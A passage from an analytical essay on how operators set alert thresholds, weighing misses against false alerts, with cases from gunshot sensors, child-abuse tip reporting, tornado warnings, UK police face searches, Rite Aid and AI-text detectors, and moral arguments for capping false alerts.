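Some of those minutes matter more than others, though, because someone who has been shot needs help more urgently than most callers. An alert also saves far more than 93 seconds if nobody calls 911, and Topper and Ferrazares cite an estimate that people report only 12% of gunfire. SoundThinking cites a University of Chicago Crime Lab estimate of about a three-in-four chance that the sensors were saving some 85 lives a year in Chicago. Topper and Ferrazares found no significant change in the number of gunshot victims, but both findings could be right if faster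 help allowed more victims to survive. The delays could also lead to deaths, because police arrived 69 seconds later at calls for emergency medical services, and ambulance crews sometimes have to wait for the police before entering a dangerous scene.

Chicago turned the sensors off in September 2024. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* compared the six months before with the six months after and found that response times for urgent calls other than gunshots fell by 4.2 minutes in areas that lost sensors. SoundThinking objects that this compares summer with winter, that response times also fell by about two minutes in areas without sensors, that the two kinds of area are too different to compare, and that the analysis leaves out gunshot calls.

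The first two objections are good, and they rule out crediting the shutdown with the full 4.2 minutes. But the UChicago Justice Project also compared the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025, which largely accounts for seasonal differences. Response times improved by 2.36 minutes in the former sensor areas and 1.10 minutes elsewhere. That difference, about a minute and a quarter, is similar to the delay that Topper and Ferrazares found when the sensors arrived. Part or all of it could still come from an 11% fall in violent crime in the former sensor areas, which would itself have freed officers. Leaving out gunshot calls makes sense for measuring crowding, the delay to everyone else, but the analysis therefore can't show whether people who were shot waited longer.

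### Reports that police can't use

An alert can be true and still waste a responder's time. American law requires online companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material on their services once they become aware of it. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the duty to online enticement and child sex trafficking. But the law doesn't dictate what a report should contain (The Washington Times, 2026), so a company that sends one with no suspect or location may still have complied.

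The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC marked about 53,000 of them, or one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. It classed more than 4.5 million as "informational", either because the company had supplied too little for the police to act on or because the image was already circulating widely and had been reported many times. Amazon AI Services sent more than a million reports about material it had detected in AI training data. The police couldn't act on any of these reports, though all of the images may have been illegal.

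Meta sent nearly 11 million reports, more than half of the total. In February 2026, police officers testified that its automated reports included many tips they couldn't use. Information that Senator Charles Grassley released in April supports their testimony. The Washington Times reports that investigators closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because the reports had too little information to open an investigation. Those figures may cover only reports about trafficking and enticement. However, Meta isn't among the 12 companies that NCMEC lists as leaving out adequate location information in more than half of their reports.

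NCMEC told Grassley that poor reports waste "valuable and limited law enforcement resources", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026). In a letter to Grassley, Meta wrote that it had introduced safeguards against duplicate and "low-signal" reports, and that NCMEC had failed to acknowledge more than 100 technical improvements a Meta team had launched or advanced since May 2024. A Meta spokesperson said in April that the company would keep refining its reports. Since that complaint to Grassley, NCMEC has written that Meta and the seven other companies he contacted have significantly improved their reporting, the committee announced.

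A stricter threshold would solve only part of this problem. It could reduce false alerts, such as the images of adults that NCMEC criticised TikTok and Discord for reporting. It would not help with correct reports that lack a location, and it could suppress a report about a child who is being abused. Adding the missing information would be a better remedy for those reports. Duplicates need a different remedy. Only 48% of the images that companies submitted in 2025 were unique, and NCMEC's software recognises images that its staff have already labelled, so staff don't have to view them again. Like the dispatcher who shortens her calls, NCMEC can then process more reports without asking companies to send fewer.

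### When people stop believing alerts

Dummer told Eastman that the crash calls were "kind of desensitizing us a little bit", but her team still looked into every one. That policy guards against dilution but causes the most crowding. If the dispatchers had started ignoring the calls, other callers would have got through faster, but eventually someone in a real crash would have gone without help.

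Dilution can defeat the purpose of a lower threshold:

chance that a harmful case gets a response = hit rate × chance that people act on a true alert

Even an operator who cares only about missed harmful cases has a reason to limit false alerts, because they can make people less likely to act on true ones. Suppose a system catches 80% of harmful cases and people act on 90% of its true alerts. Then 72% of harmful cases get a response. If a lower threshold lets the system catch 90% of harmful cases, but the extra false alerts mean that people act on only 75% of true alerts, then only 67.5% of harmful cases get a response.

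Tornado warnings offer some of the best evidence on whether false alerts use up shared attention. About three in four American tornado warnings are false, a share meteorologists call the false-alarm ratio. This ratio is one minus the precision, which is different from the false-alert rate.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. Other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. They found that false alarms and the length of advance warning had effects of about the same size, so the National Weather Service couldn't expect to save lives by detecting more tornadoes if that also meant more false alarms, or by doing the reverse.

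Forecasters have since moved towards fewer warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that their skill hadn't changed but that they had adopted "a higher threshold for warning". The simple cost rule would hardly justify a higher threshold, because an unnecessary hour in a basement does far less harm than a death. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) cites an argument by Roulston and Smith that the thresholds of real weather-warning systems make sense only if false alarms reduce people's response to later warnings.

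Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, so they didn't observe whether people had ignored the warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning in their county and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to take shelter or any other protective action. But nearly two-thirds of people rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 10, although the ratio was above 50% in most areas. The actual ratio didn't predict people's beliefs about false alarms, and those beliefs didn't predict whether they took protective action. It is hard to see how false alarms could have changed people's behaviour if people didn't notice them, so some other difference between the counties may explain the result. Trainor and colleagues also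 urged "significant caution".

A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed about 4,000 people in 12 south-eastern states and found no such effect. On average, people thought 39% of local tornado warnings were false, but the true figure for their counties was almost 90%. People in counties where a higher share of warnings were false were no less likely to report having taken protective action, and those who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report it. 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said it would make them second-guess future warnings.

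These answers are weaker evidence than they look, because people may misremember what they did or overstate how sensibly they would behave. The survey was also limited in its ability to detect an effect, since about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. Still, experiments suggest that the effect is small. PreventionWeb reports that University of Washington researchers found false alarms made people less willing to follow weather warnings. But *Socio-meteorology* describes an experiment in which the effect was so slight that the researchers found no evidence that reducing false alarms would significantly improve compliance.

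One possible reason for the weak results is that people often don't find out that a tornado warning was false. As Trainor and colleagues note, the National Weather Service has no system for telling them, and a tornado that touches down a few miles away may convince them that the warning was right. But residents of the town of Carnation, where an emergency siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, know that those alarms were false. One told Nautilus that if she heard the siren again she would wait to find out whether it was real, adding, "I just don't trust it anymore." Dispatchers and police officers also learn how most of their alerts turn out, and they receive far more of them than any household does. Dilution may therefore be a greater danger among responders than the tornado surveys suggest.

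## Do operators give too little weight to costs borne by others?

Skiers' phones, Chicago's gunshot sensors and Meta's automated reports all took up the time of people who had no say over the thresholds. Cases like these suggest a general argument:

1. Operators choose the threshold that minimises the costs they feel.
2. They feel a larger share of the cost of a miss than of the cost of a false alert.
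3. Their thresholds are therefore lower than the social threshold.

If an operator discounts the cost of false alerts more than the cost of misses, it will set its alert threshold too low. For example, an operator that counts half the cost of a miss but only a tenth of the cost of a false alert will set its threshold, in odds, at a fifth of the level that would be best for society.

If the costs an operator feels include sympathy for strangers, the first premise is true almost by definition, because we could describe any choice as minimising the costs the operator cares about. The argument is more useful if felt costs mean only money, staff time, blame and legal risk. Sympathy could then lead an operator to choose a higher threshold than those costs justify, which would make the first premise false. The second premise may also be false for a chatbot company that loses users when it reports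 them to the police.

### The Police National Database

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a frame from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software returns faces whose similarity to the suspect's passes a threshold. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police forces and other agencies run about 25,000 searches a month. A trained operator has to look at each possible match and send any convincing one to an investigating officer, who checks it again. Police treat a match as intelligence, not evidence.

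A false alert here harms someone whose custody photograph happens to look like the suspect's picture, because it could make them a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. That person doesn't use the database and may never find out about the search.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test that the Home Office commissioned. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, all acting-agency extras or young police cadets. It mixed a custody-style photograph of each volunteer into about 180,000 real custody images, split equally between Asian, Black and white men and women. To measure the hit rate, it ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photographs were in the database. To measure the false-alert rate, it ran 3,914 searches with the volunteer's own photograph left out of the database, so anyone the software returned was the wrong person.

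| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alert rate | White volunteers | Asian volunteers | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

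The last four columns break down the false-alert rate. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The threshold therefore serves mainly to prevent the software from returning a match when the person isn't in the database.

If half of all searches were for people in the database, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 would add about 1.6 false alerts for each extra hit. Going from 0.80 to 0.75 would add about 21, and going from 0.75 to 0.70 about 65. A police force could easily defend the first step, but the last would need checks that are very reliable and take very little effort.

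At a threshold of 0.80, the false-alert rate for Black women was about 100 times the 0.1% rate for white women. That ratio is imprecise because very few searches for white women produced a false match. Lower thresholds reduce the ratio but increase the difference in percentage points. At 0.70, 72% of searches for Black women returned a false match, compared with 15% for white women.

The laboratory also estimated who the top false matches would be if the people police searched for had the same demographic mix as the people they arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would make up 27% of these matches, although they account for only about 7% of the arrests in the data. Black women would make up 9% of the matches and 1% of the arrests. White men would be the largest group, at 29%, but they account for 69% of the arrests.

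A high enough threshold removes the differences in false alerts but creates a difference in misses. At 0.90, the software found 99% of the Asian men in the database but only 83% of the Black men. A crime victim's chance of seeing the case solved would then depend on the ethnicity of the person who committed the crime.

All of these rates would be different in real use. The volunteers' pictures were generally good, while security footage is often blurred. The real database is also about 100 times larger. If a search of 180,000 strangers has a 0.2% chance of returning a false match, a search of 19 million would have a chance of roughly 20%, assuming that each additional 180,000 strangers add an independent chance. If custody photographs have the same demographic mix as arrests, the real database also contains far more potential lookalikes for white men than the test did, and the gaps between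 groups could be smaller.

### The higher threshold and its reversal

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey describe the response in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, based on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the differences between groups but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed its order the following month.

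This fits the argument well. The forces noticed the missing leads within weeks and had a council to complain to. The people whom the higher threshold spared from a false match couldn't have known they had been spared, so they had no reason to object when the council lowered the threshold again.

But the original order is evidence against the first premise. The council raised the threshold because of a harm that fell mainly on people outside the police, and it did so before any newspaper had reported the harm. It may have acted out of fairness or because public bodies have a legal duty to consider equality. Either way, the concern was enough to make the council raise the threshold, but not enough to make it resist the complaints.

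The documents describe the effect on police work as significant, and the forces said that "a once effective tactic" now produced results "of limited benefit". But if forces measure success by leads, a false match counts as a benefit until someone rules it out. A force could sincerely believe that the higher threshold had ruined a good tool even if most of the matches it lost were false.

### Were the lost matches correct?

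At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have removed every possible match from about 10,500 of them. Wilding and Boffey don't report how many of the lost matches were correct, and we can't work it out from the two percentages.

Suppose that police pictures were as clear as the laboratory's, and that the higher threshold was 0.90, with a hit rate of 92% and no false alerts. About 15% of searches would then have been for someone in the database, since 92% of 15% is roughly 14%. The lower threshold would have found nearly all of those people, but it would also have returned only wrong matches in another 41% of searches. About one in 40 of the matches that disappeared at the higher threshold would have been correct.

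Now suppose the pictures were so poor that even correct matches got low scores. Suppose also that 56% of searches were for someone in the database, every possible match was right, and only a quarter of those matches passed the higher threshold. The share of searches returning a match would again fall from 56% to 14%, but every lost match would have been correct.

Scottish figures are closer to the first possibility. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that Police Scotland ran 3,813 searches of the database in 2023–24, before the threshold changed, and got 57 positive matches or leads. If 56% of those searches returned a possible match, only about one in 37 searches with a possible match produced anything useful. However, Scotland's share may have been different from 56%, and a correct match can go unrecorded if officers don't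 report back.

Even if nearly all the lost matches were wrong, restoring the lower threshold could have been reasonable. In the first scenario, police would get one more correct match for about every 37 searches that returned only wrong ones. If a trained operator could reliably dismiss each wrong face at a glance, each additional correct match might take half an hour of work, which is a small effort to identify a rapist. If one wrong match in 100 led police to question an innocent person, they would also question about one innocent person for every three additional correct matches.

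The Home Office defends the system by pointing to these checks. Inspectors have since found that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches without checking them enough, and that police didn't always record their use of the system, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face-comparison software. According to Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people police had questioned after a false match.

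The police could find out how many correct matches they would lose at the higher threshold by taking old cases in which other evidence later confirmed the suspect's identity and searching for those suspects again at both thresholds. This would not inconvenience the public. Operators could also record whether each possible match turned out to be right.

### After the test became public

The Home Office published the test results in December 2025, but both it and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using. The Home Office did say that the software finds over 99% of people who are in the database "at the operational setting". In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the false-alert rate was 2.7% or more.

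Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias only about a week before publication, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee police forces, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design" (Quinn, *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*).

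The police reissued their guidance on checking matches, and the Home Office asked for the inspection that later criticised those checks. CaraComp reports that police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. If the 74% figure is comparable with the earlier ones, searches now return possible matches more often than they did before the council raised the threshold.

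A better detector may make this dispute less important. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that software from another company, Idemia, found everyone in the test database and produced no false alerts for any group, across a range of thresholds. The Home Office planned to try its new algorithm in early 2026. The existing software dates from 2020, and its maker has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. An operator that doesn't suffer from false alerts has less reason to pay for an upgrade, so giving them too little weight could do harm even if nobody changes the threshold.

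The government now intends to create an independent body to enforce standards for police use of such technology, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

### Rite Aid

An older American case comes closer to plain neglect. Between 2012 and 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The company could lose stock if the system missed a shoplifter, but shoppers bore the harm of false alerts. In a complaint filed in December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches. According to the complaint, staff followed shoppers, searched them, accused them in front of friends or family, or called the police, and in one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

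One picture in Rite Aid's database set off more than 900 alerts at over 130 stores in five days, in cities from New York to Seattle. No shoplifter could have been in all those places, so the company could have recognised many of the alerts as false without investigating them. The commission alleged that Rite Aid had neither tested the system's accuracy before using it nor tracked how often it was wrong. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black or Asian areas than in mainly white ones.

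Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to a settlement that banned it from using face recognition for security for five years. The case supports the second premise, because the company had much more reason to notice theft than to notice a humiliated shopper. It is less clear evidence about the company's values, because a company that never counts its false alerts may not care about them or may not realise how many there are.

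### Evidence that people do care

People treat strangers much more kindly in laboratory experiments. Crockett and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to Others Outweighs Harm to Self in Moral Decision Making*, asked volunteers to choose between options that paired different amounts of money with different numbers of painful electric shocks. The volunteer always kept the money, but the shocks went to the volunteer in some choices and to an anonymous stranger in others. Most people demanded more money to increase the stranger's shocks than to increase their own, and gave up more money to reduce the stranger's shocks than to reduce their own.

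If operators weighed costs like these volunteers, their thresholds would be too high. But the volunteers knew that a real person would feel every shock they chose, and they were making money from that person's pain, which most people find shameful. Someone who lowers the threshold of a school's gun detector doesn't profit personally and probably believes she is protecting children. She also never meets the student the police will search. The experiment shows that people aren't always selfish when the victim is a stranger, but it is weak evidence of how someone chooses between two groups of strangers when she has only one of them in mind.

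Some operators do stop using a system because of false alerts. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania helped to test Wi-AI, a detector that looks for hidden weapons by measuring how people and their belongings disturb Wi-Fi signals. The school switched it off because it kept mistaking binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The district had hoped for 95% accuracy, but the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, told a local television station that the system was "not near 95%".

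Even 95% might not have been good enough. If that meant flagging 5% of harmless students, a school with 1,000 students would get about 50 false alerts every morning.

Hempfield is weak evidence of concern for third parties, because the district had good reasons of its own to stop. Its staff would have had to deal with those 50 students at the door. In Baltimore County, by contrast, the vendor's reviewers filter out most of the gun detector's mistakes before school staff see them. Hempfield also gave up little by switching off. It will get its money back, and it still has the walk-through weapons detector it used before, so it didn't have to accept many more misses. CurvePoint, which makes Wi-AI, says the school was only a test site. Even on the most cynical reading of the first premise, we would expect an operator to stop when its own staff have to deal with false alerts and it loses little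 by stopping.

Essex Police are a better counterexample. The force paused its live face-recognition cameras after finding that they might be inaccurate or biased, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Passers-by would have suffered most from those errors, and the force stopped using a tool it wanted. It paused the cameras before the regulator's audit, though perhaps with the audit in mind. By contrast, police kept searching the national database despite a similar problem.

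### Why a threshold might be too low

When a threshold really is too low, the operator may know about the harm to third parties but care less about it than about its own costs. The argument seems to be that operators weigh harm selfishly in this way, but several other causes would produce the same threshold.

Misses may be easier to see than false alarms. A school shooting leads the news for days, whereas a student who is wrongly searched may not tell his parents. An operator that gave both harms their proper weight would still get the threshold wrong if it heard about only one of them. False matches from searches of stored photographs are even less visible than those from street cameras, because the person wrongly matched may never meet a police officer. Police also seem to take less care with these searches, since the ICO's audits found weaker compliance with data protection rules for them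 than for live cameras, according to *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026).

The law can also penalise only one kind of error. A bank may risk a fine for failing to report a suspicious payment but not for reporting an innocent customer, so even a bank that cared about its customers might report too many of them. Such penalties don't explain the police database very well, since a force rarely faces a legal penalty for failing to identify someone in a picture, while using a biased system exposes it to claims of discrimination.

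Finally, the operator may never have measured its false alerts. That can be an oversight, but people also avoid information that would make them behave better. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, gave players a choice between $6 for themselves with $1 for a partner, and $5 each. About three-quarters chose the equal split. In another version, players could see their own payoffs but had to click a button, at no cost, to see their partner's. Nearly half didn't click, and selfish choices became much more common. Rite Aid's failure to count its false matches could be an oversight or this kind of avoidance.

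A low threshold may also reflect an honest disagreement about facts. Police chiefs who believed that trained operators would catch every wrong match had little reason to worry about a few thousand extra wrong matches, even if they cared a great deal about the people in the photographs.

Ignorance of the bias can't explain the reversal in the police database case, because the council knew about the bias and had just acted on it. But it apparently didn't know how many innocent people the false matches had affected, or how many of the lost matches were correct. It remains plausible that the council gave too much weight to its own interests, that lost leads were more visible than the harm to innocent people, or that the council trusted human checks too much.

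Separating these explanations would take a deliberate comparison. A regulator could work with 90 school districts that use the same gun detector, and have independent reviewers count each district's false alerts and record what happened to the students involved. It could give 30 districts their own results in confidence, publish the results of another 30, and for now tell the last 30 nothing. If the districts that got confidential results raised their thresholds, ignorance was part of the problem. If only those with published results did, they were probably responding to blame. If neither group changed anything, the regulator could charge some of them for each false alert. If districts responded only to the charge, that would suggest they had given too little weight to harm to students. Districts that still did nothing might be right that their thresholds were already high enough.

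Changes in the law offer another test. If a state began to fine operators for misses, and thresholds fell there but not in neighbouring states, the penalty would be the likely cause. Comparing reactions to famous errors is less reliable, because operators can respond without changing their thresholds. OpenAI loosened its criterion after the Tumbler Ridge attack, whereas Baltimore County retrained its staff after the Kenwood search. Both had other reasons for what they did, so the difference may not reflect a bias towards avoiding misses.

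A laboratory experiment could isolate selfish weighing better. Volunteers would set the threshold for a simulated detector, with the same payment at stake for every miss and every false alert. The groups would differ only in whether a false alert took money from the volunteer or from a stranger. Crockett and colleagues' results suggest that volunteers might be more careful with the stranger's money than with their own. If they stopped being careful when they had to click a button to see the stranger's losses, making operators look at their false alerts could work better than appealing to their consciences.

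## Limits on false alerts that may not be traded away

Under the cost-minimising rule, enough extra hits can outweigh any number of false alerts, so even an operator that gave full weight to every external cost could justify a great deal of harm to third parties. The alternative is to set a cap on the false-alert rate first, and then reduce misses only as far as the cap allows.

### Fixing the false-alert rate first

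Since the 1930s, statisticians have followed Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson in fixing the chance of one kind of error and then choosing the test that makes the other kind as rare as possible. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best test ranks cases by likelihood ratio. For alerts, the operator lowers the threshold on that ratio until the false-alert rate reaches the cap.

An operator can set a threshold that caps false alerts without knowing the base rate or how much harm each type of error does. The operator only needs scores from a large sample of harmless cases. If at most 0.5% of harmless cases may trigger an alert, the threshold is the score that one in 200 of them reaches.

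In the earlier example of scanning 100,000 people, the system would catch 282 of the 1,000 dangerous people and flag 495 harmless ones under a 0.5% cap. At the social threshold, it caught 440 dangerous people and flagged 1,557 harmless ones. The cap protects harmless people more strictly than the cost rule does, but if the costs in that example are right, it raises the total cost from about 71,000 to 76,000.

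### A cap for AI-text detectors

When universities use software to look for AI-written essays, a false alert can put an honest student through a misconduct hearing. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose comparing detectors by a "policy cap". Each detector scores text on its own scale, so 0.9 from one doesn't mean the same as 0.9 from another. They therefore chose a false-alert rate, adjusted each detector's threshold to meet it, and compared how much AI text each one missed.

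The test used 1,992 passages written by people before 2020: news articles, blogs, product reviews, restaurant reviews, résumés and extracts from novels. Four language models each wrote a set of passages of similar length and content. The table shows the share of AI passages that each detector missed under a 0.5% cap on false alerts. The first three detectors are commercial products, and RoBERTa is a free one from 2020.

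| Detector | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1% | 0.35% | 0.1% | 0.35% |
| OriginalityAI | 7.2% | 23.0% | 9.6% | 0.8% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

GPTZero is much better than its row suggests. It scored about 14 of the human passages so high that its false-alert rate was 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. A cap of 0.5% allows only nine false alerts, so GPTZero could meet it only by flagging nothing. At a cap of 1%, it missed between 0.2% and 2.9% of AI passages. Five fewer false alerts would have met the stricter cap, and 14 errors in a sample of this size are compatible with a true rate of about 0.4% to 1.2%. A university that wants to enforce a strict cap needs a much larger sample.

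Jabarian and Imas also set the thresholds and measured the errors on the same passages, so the false alert rate could exceed the cap on new text. None of the passages was a student essay. A cap also limits only false alerts, and people who cheat can increase the number of misses. When the researchers ran the AI passages through a tool that rewrites text to evade detection, GPTZero missed between 26% and 77% of them, depending on the genre and the model, even at thresholds chosen to suit it. Pangram never missed more than 5%. The researchers expect these results to change as detectors and language models change, and they recommend regular audits.

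### Must some students be wrongly accused?

Even if the average false-alert rate is 0.5%, the rate for some writers could be much higher. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) argues that this is unavoidable if a detector has only one piece of text and no information about how its supposed author usually writes.

The argument uses total variation distance, which is the largest gap that any detector could achieve between its chance of flagging text from one source and its chance of flagging text from another. The distance is 0 if the two sources are indistinguishable and 1 if a perfect detector could always tell them apart. Suppose the distance between a student's writing and an AI's is 0.05. A detector that flags 80% of the AI's essays must then flag at least 75% of hers. If 10% of students write like this, the average false-alert rate is at least 7.5%, even if the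 detector never flags anyone else. In general:

average false-alert rate ≥ share of students who write like the AI × (hit rate − distance)

A university could instead insist that no student face a false-alert rate above 1%. But if even one student's writing is within 0.05 of the AI's, the hit rate can't exceed 6%, which makes the detector nearly worthless.

The proof is sound, but its practical importance depends on how many students write like an AI, which nobody has measured. Garland offers the 10% and the 0.05 only as illustrations. A distance of 0.05 is so small that, given an even mix of the student's essays and the AI's, the best possible detector would identify the source correctly only 52.5% of the time. Garland thinks such distances are plausible for students writing in a second language, partly because Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that seven detectors misclassified 61.3% of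 English-test essays by non-native speakers. But those errors could mean either that the essays resembled AI text or that the detectors were bad.

Pangram's results limit how large the problem can be, at least for the passages in that test. It caught more than 99.6% of AI text with a false-alert rate of 0.5%. Garland's formula implies that no more than about 0.5% of the human passages can have come from writers within 0.05 of the AI. Student writing may differ, especially on tasks such as summarising an article in 500 words, which leave little room for personal style. A university could find out by running the detector on essays its students wrote under supervision.

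### The moral argument for a cap

The case for a cap rests on an objection to adding up costs across people:

1. Small gains to many people don't cancel a large harm to one.
2. Third parties haven't consented to the risk of a false alert and may gain nothing from it.
3. The operator therefore owes each of them a justification for exposing her to that risk, and a favourable total isn't enough.
4. A cap can provide that justification.

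Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, supports the first premise with a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10. Hansson argues that a rational manager may still refuse to send him, because doing so would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

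The example is about a risk concentrated on one person. If every student has the same 0.5% chance of being falsely accused, their risk is more like the neighbours' than the repairman's. If we share Hansson's intuition, we have more reason to protect the few students whom a detector flags repeatedly than to reduce a small risk that everyone shares.

The second premise is true of only some third parties. A shopper may gain nothing from a store's cameras, but an honest student benefits if employers trust her degree. As for the third premise, Hansson says we have to show why it is acceptable to expose this particular person, whom he calls Ms Smith, to a risk, not just that the risk is acceptable in the abstract. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, similarly argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risks of significant harm without sufficient reasons.

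The fourth premise has the most to do with thresholds. A harmless person already knows she is harmless, so the false-alert rate is her own chance of setting off an alert. With a cap, the operator can promise that this chance won't exceed one in 200, whatever other people do. The operator can't promise this under the cost rule, because the socially best false-alert rate depends on how many people are dangerous. If the share of dangerous people in the scanning example rose from 1% to 5%, that rate would rise from 1.6% to 9.2%, making harmless people nearly six times as likely to set off an alert even though they hadn't changed.

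### A fair exchange of risks

A right to be free of all risk from others would make ordinary life impossible. As Hansson points out, driving through a town slightly endangers everyone who lives there, and most of them gain nothing from any given trip. He therefore asks when one person may expose another to risk.

Hansson proposes judging the whole system of risks that people impose on each other. Requiring only that somebody's benefit outweigh each risk would allow us to sacrifice one person for another, while requiring that the exposed person's benefit outweigh it would stop most traffic. Under Hansson's proposal, I may endanger you by driving if you may endanger me in the same way and we both benefit overall. The risks needn't be of the same kind, so someone who lives near one factory can benefit from the products of another. Hansson also requires that each exposed person get a fair share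 of the system's advantages. Otherwise, a system could be acceptable because it left everyone slightly better off, even if one class did all the dangerous work and another took most of the gains.

An AI-text detector could meet Hansson's criterion if all honest students faced a similar small risk and all benefited from honest grading. It would fail if a few students bore nearly all the risk for the same benefit, even if the average false-alert rate were the same. The criterion helps us judge how a system distributes false alerts, but it doesn't give a number for the cap.

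### Blackstone's ratio

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Johnson (2016), in *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*, notes that nobody takes the ten literally and that the maxim expresses a general preference for false acquittals over false convictions.

If we take Blackstone's maxim literally, a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, so a court should convict when the probability of guilt is at least 10/11, or about 91%. That standard is demanding, but a court that followed it would still accept one more false conviction to convict eleven more guilty people. The maxim therefore supports a high threshold, but a limit that holds no matter how many more guilty people could be convicted needs a different argument.

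Epps (2015) criticizes the maxim in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, arguing that it gained prominence when death was the only penalty for many crimes, and that its defenders look at errors in individual cases and ignore the effects on the whole system. Those effects could leave innocent defendants worse off, though he considers their size uncertain. A cap on false alerts could similarly backfire if people believed that a system with such a strict limit was never wrong and treated everyone it flagged as guilty.

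The public doesn't share Blackstone's preference either. *Error Aversions and Due Process* reports surveys of more than 12,000 Americans. Most rated false convictions and false acquittals as equally bad, and a sizeable minority thought false acquittals were worse. When a lawyer in one Texas trial asked 61 prospective jurors whether they agreed with Blackstone's maxim, five did and 49 didn't, though some of the 49 may have objected only to the number in it. Respondents who rated the errors equally tended to be more afraid both of crime and of false accusation, so their view doesn't seem to come from never expecting to be suspects themselves.

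### Misses have victims too

If a gun detector misses a gun and a student dies, her parents can also demand a justification addressed to her, and "we had reached our limit on false alerts" is a poor one. The first premise may even count against a cap here, because the student who dies suffers a large harm, while the many people whom police search each suffer a smaller one. The premise supports a cap when a false alert hurts one person more than a miss hurts anyone. For example, a university that expels an honest student harms her greatly, while a cheat who escapes mostly does a little harm to each of many classmates.

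A defender of caps could answer that the operator causes a false alert, while an attacker causes the death. That difference matters, but a school also has a duty to protect its students. Steigleder accepts that people can have a right to assistance, and that a more important right can override a less important one, as when someone uses another person's property to save a life. So even a moral theory built on rights can allow a school to risk searching some innocent students to save a life.

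The cap on false alerts can't be zero unless the detector is perfect or the operator never raises an alert, so someone has to choose a number. Hansson discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's observation that traditional theories of rights offer no principled way to decide how small a probability is small enough.

### Every cap implies a cost ratio

Critics can add that choosing a cap means putting a price on false alerts without admitting it. For any cap, there is a cost ratio at which the cost rule would pick the same threshold:

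implied cost ratio = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × likelihood ratio at the cap

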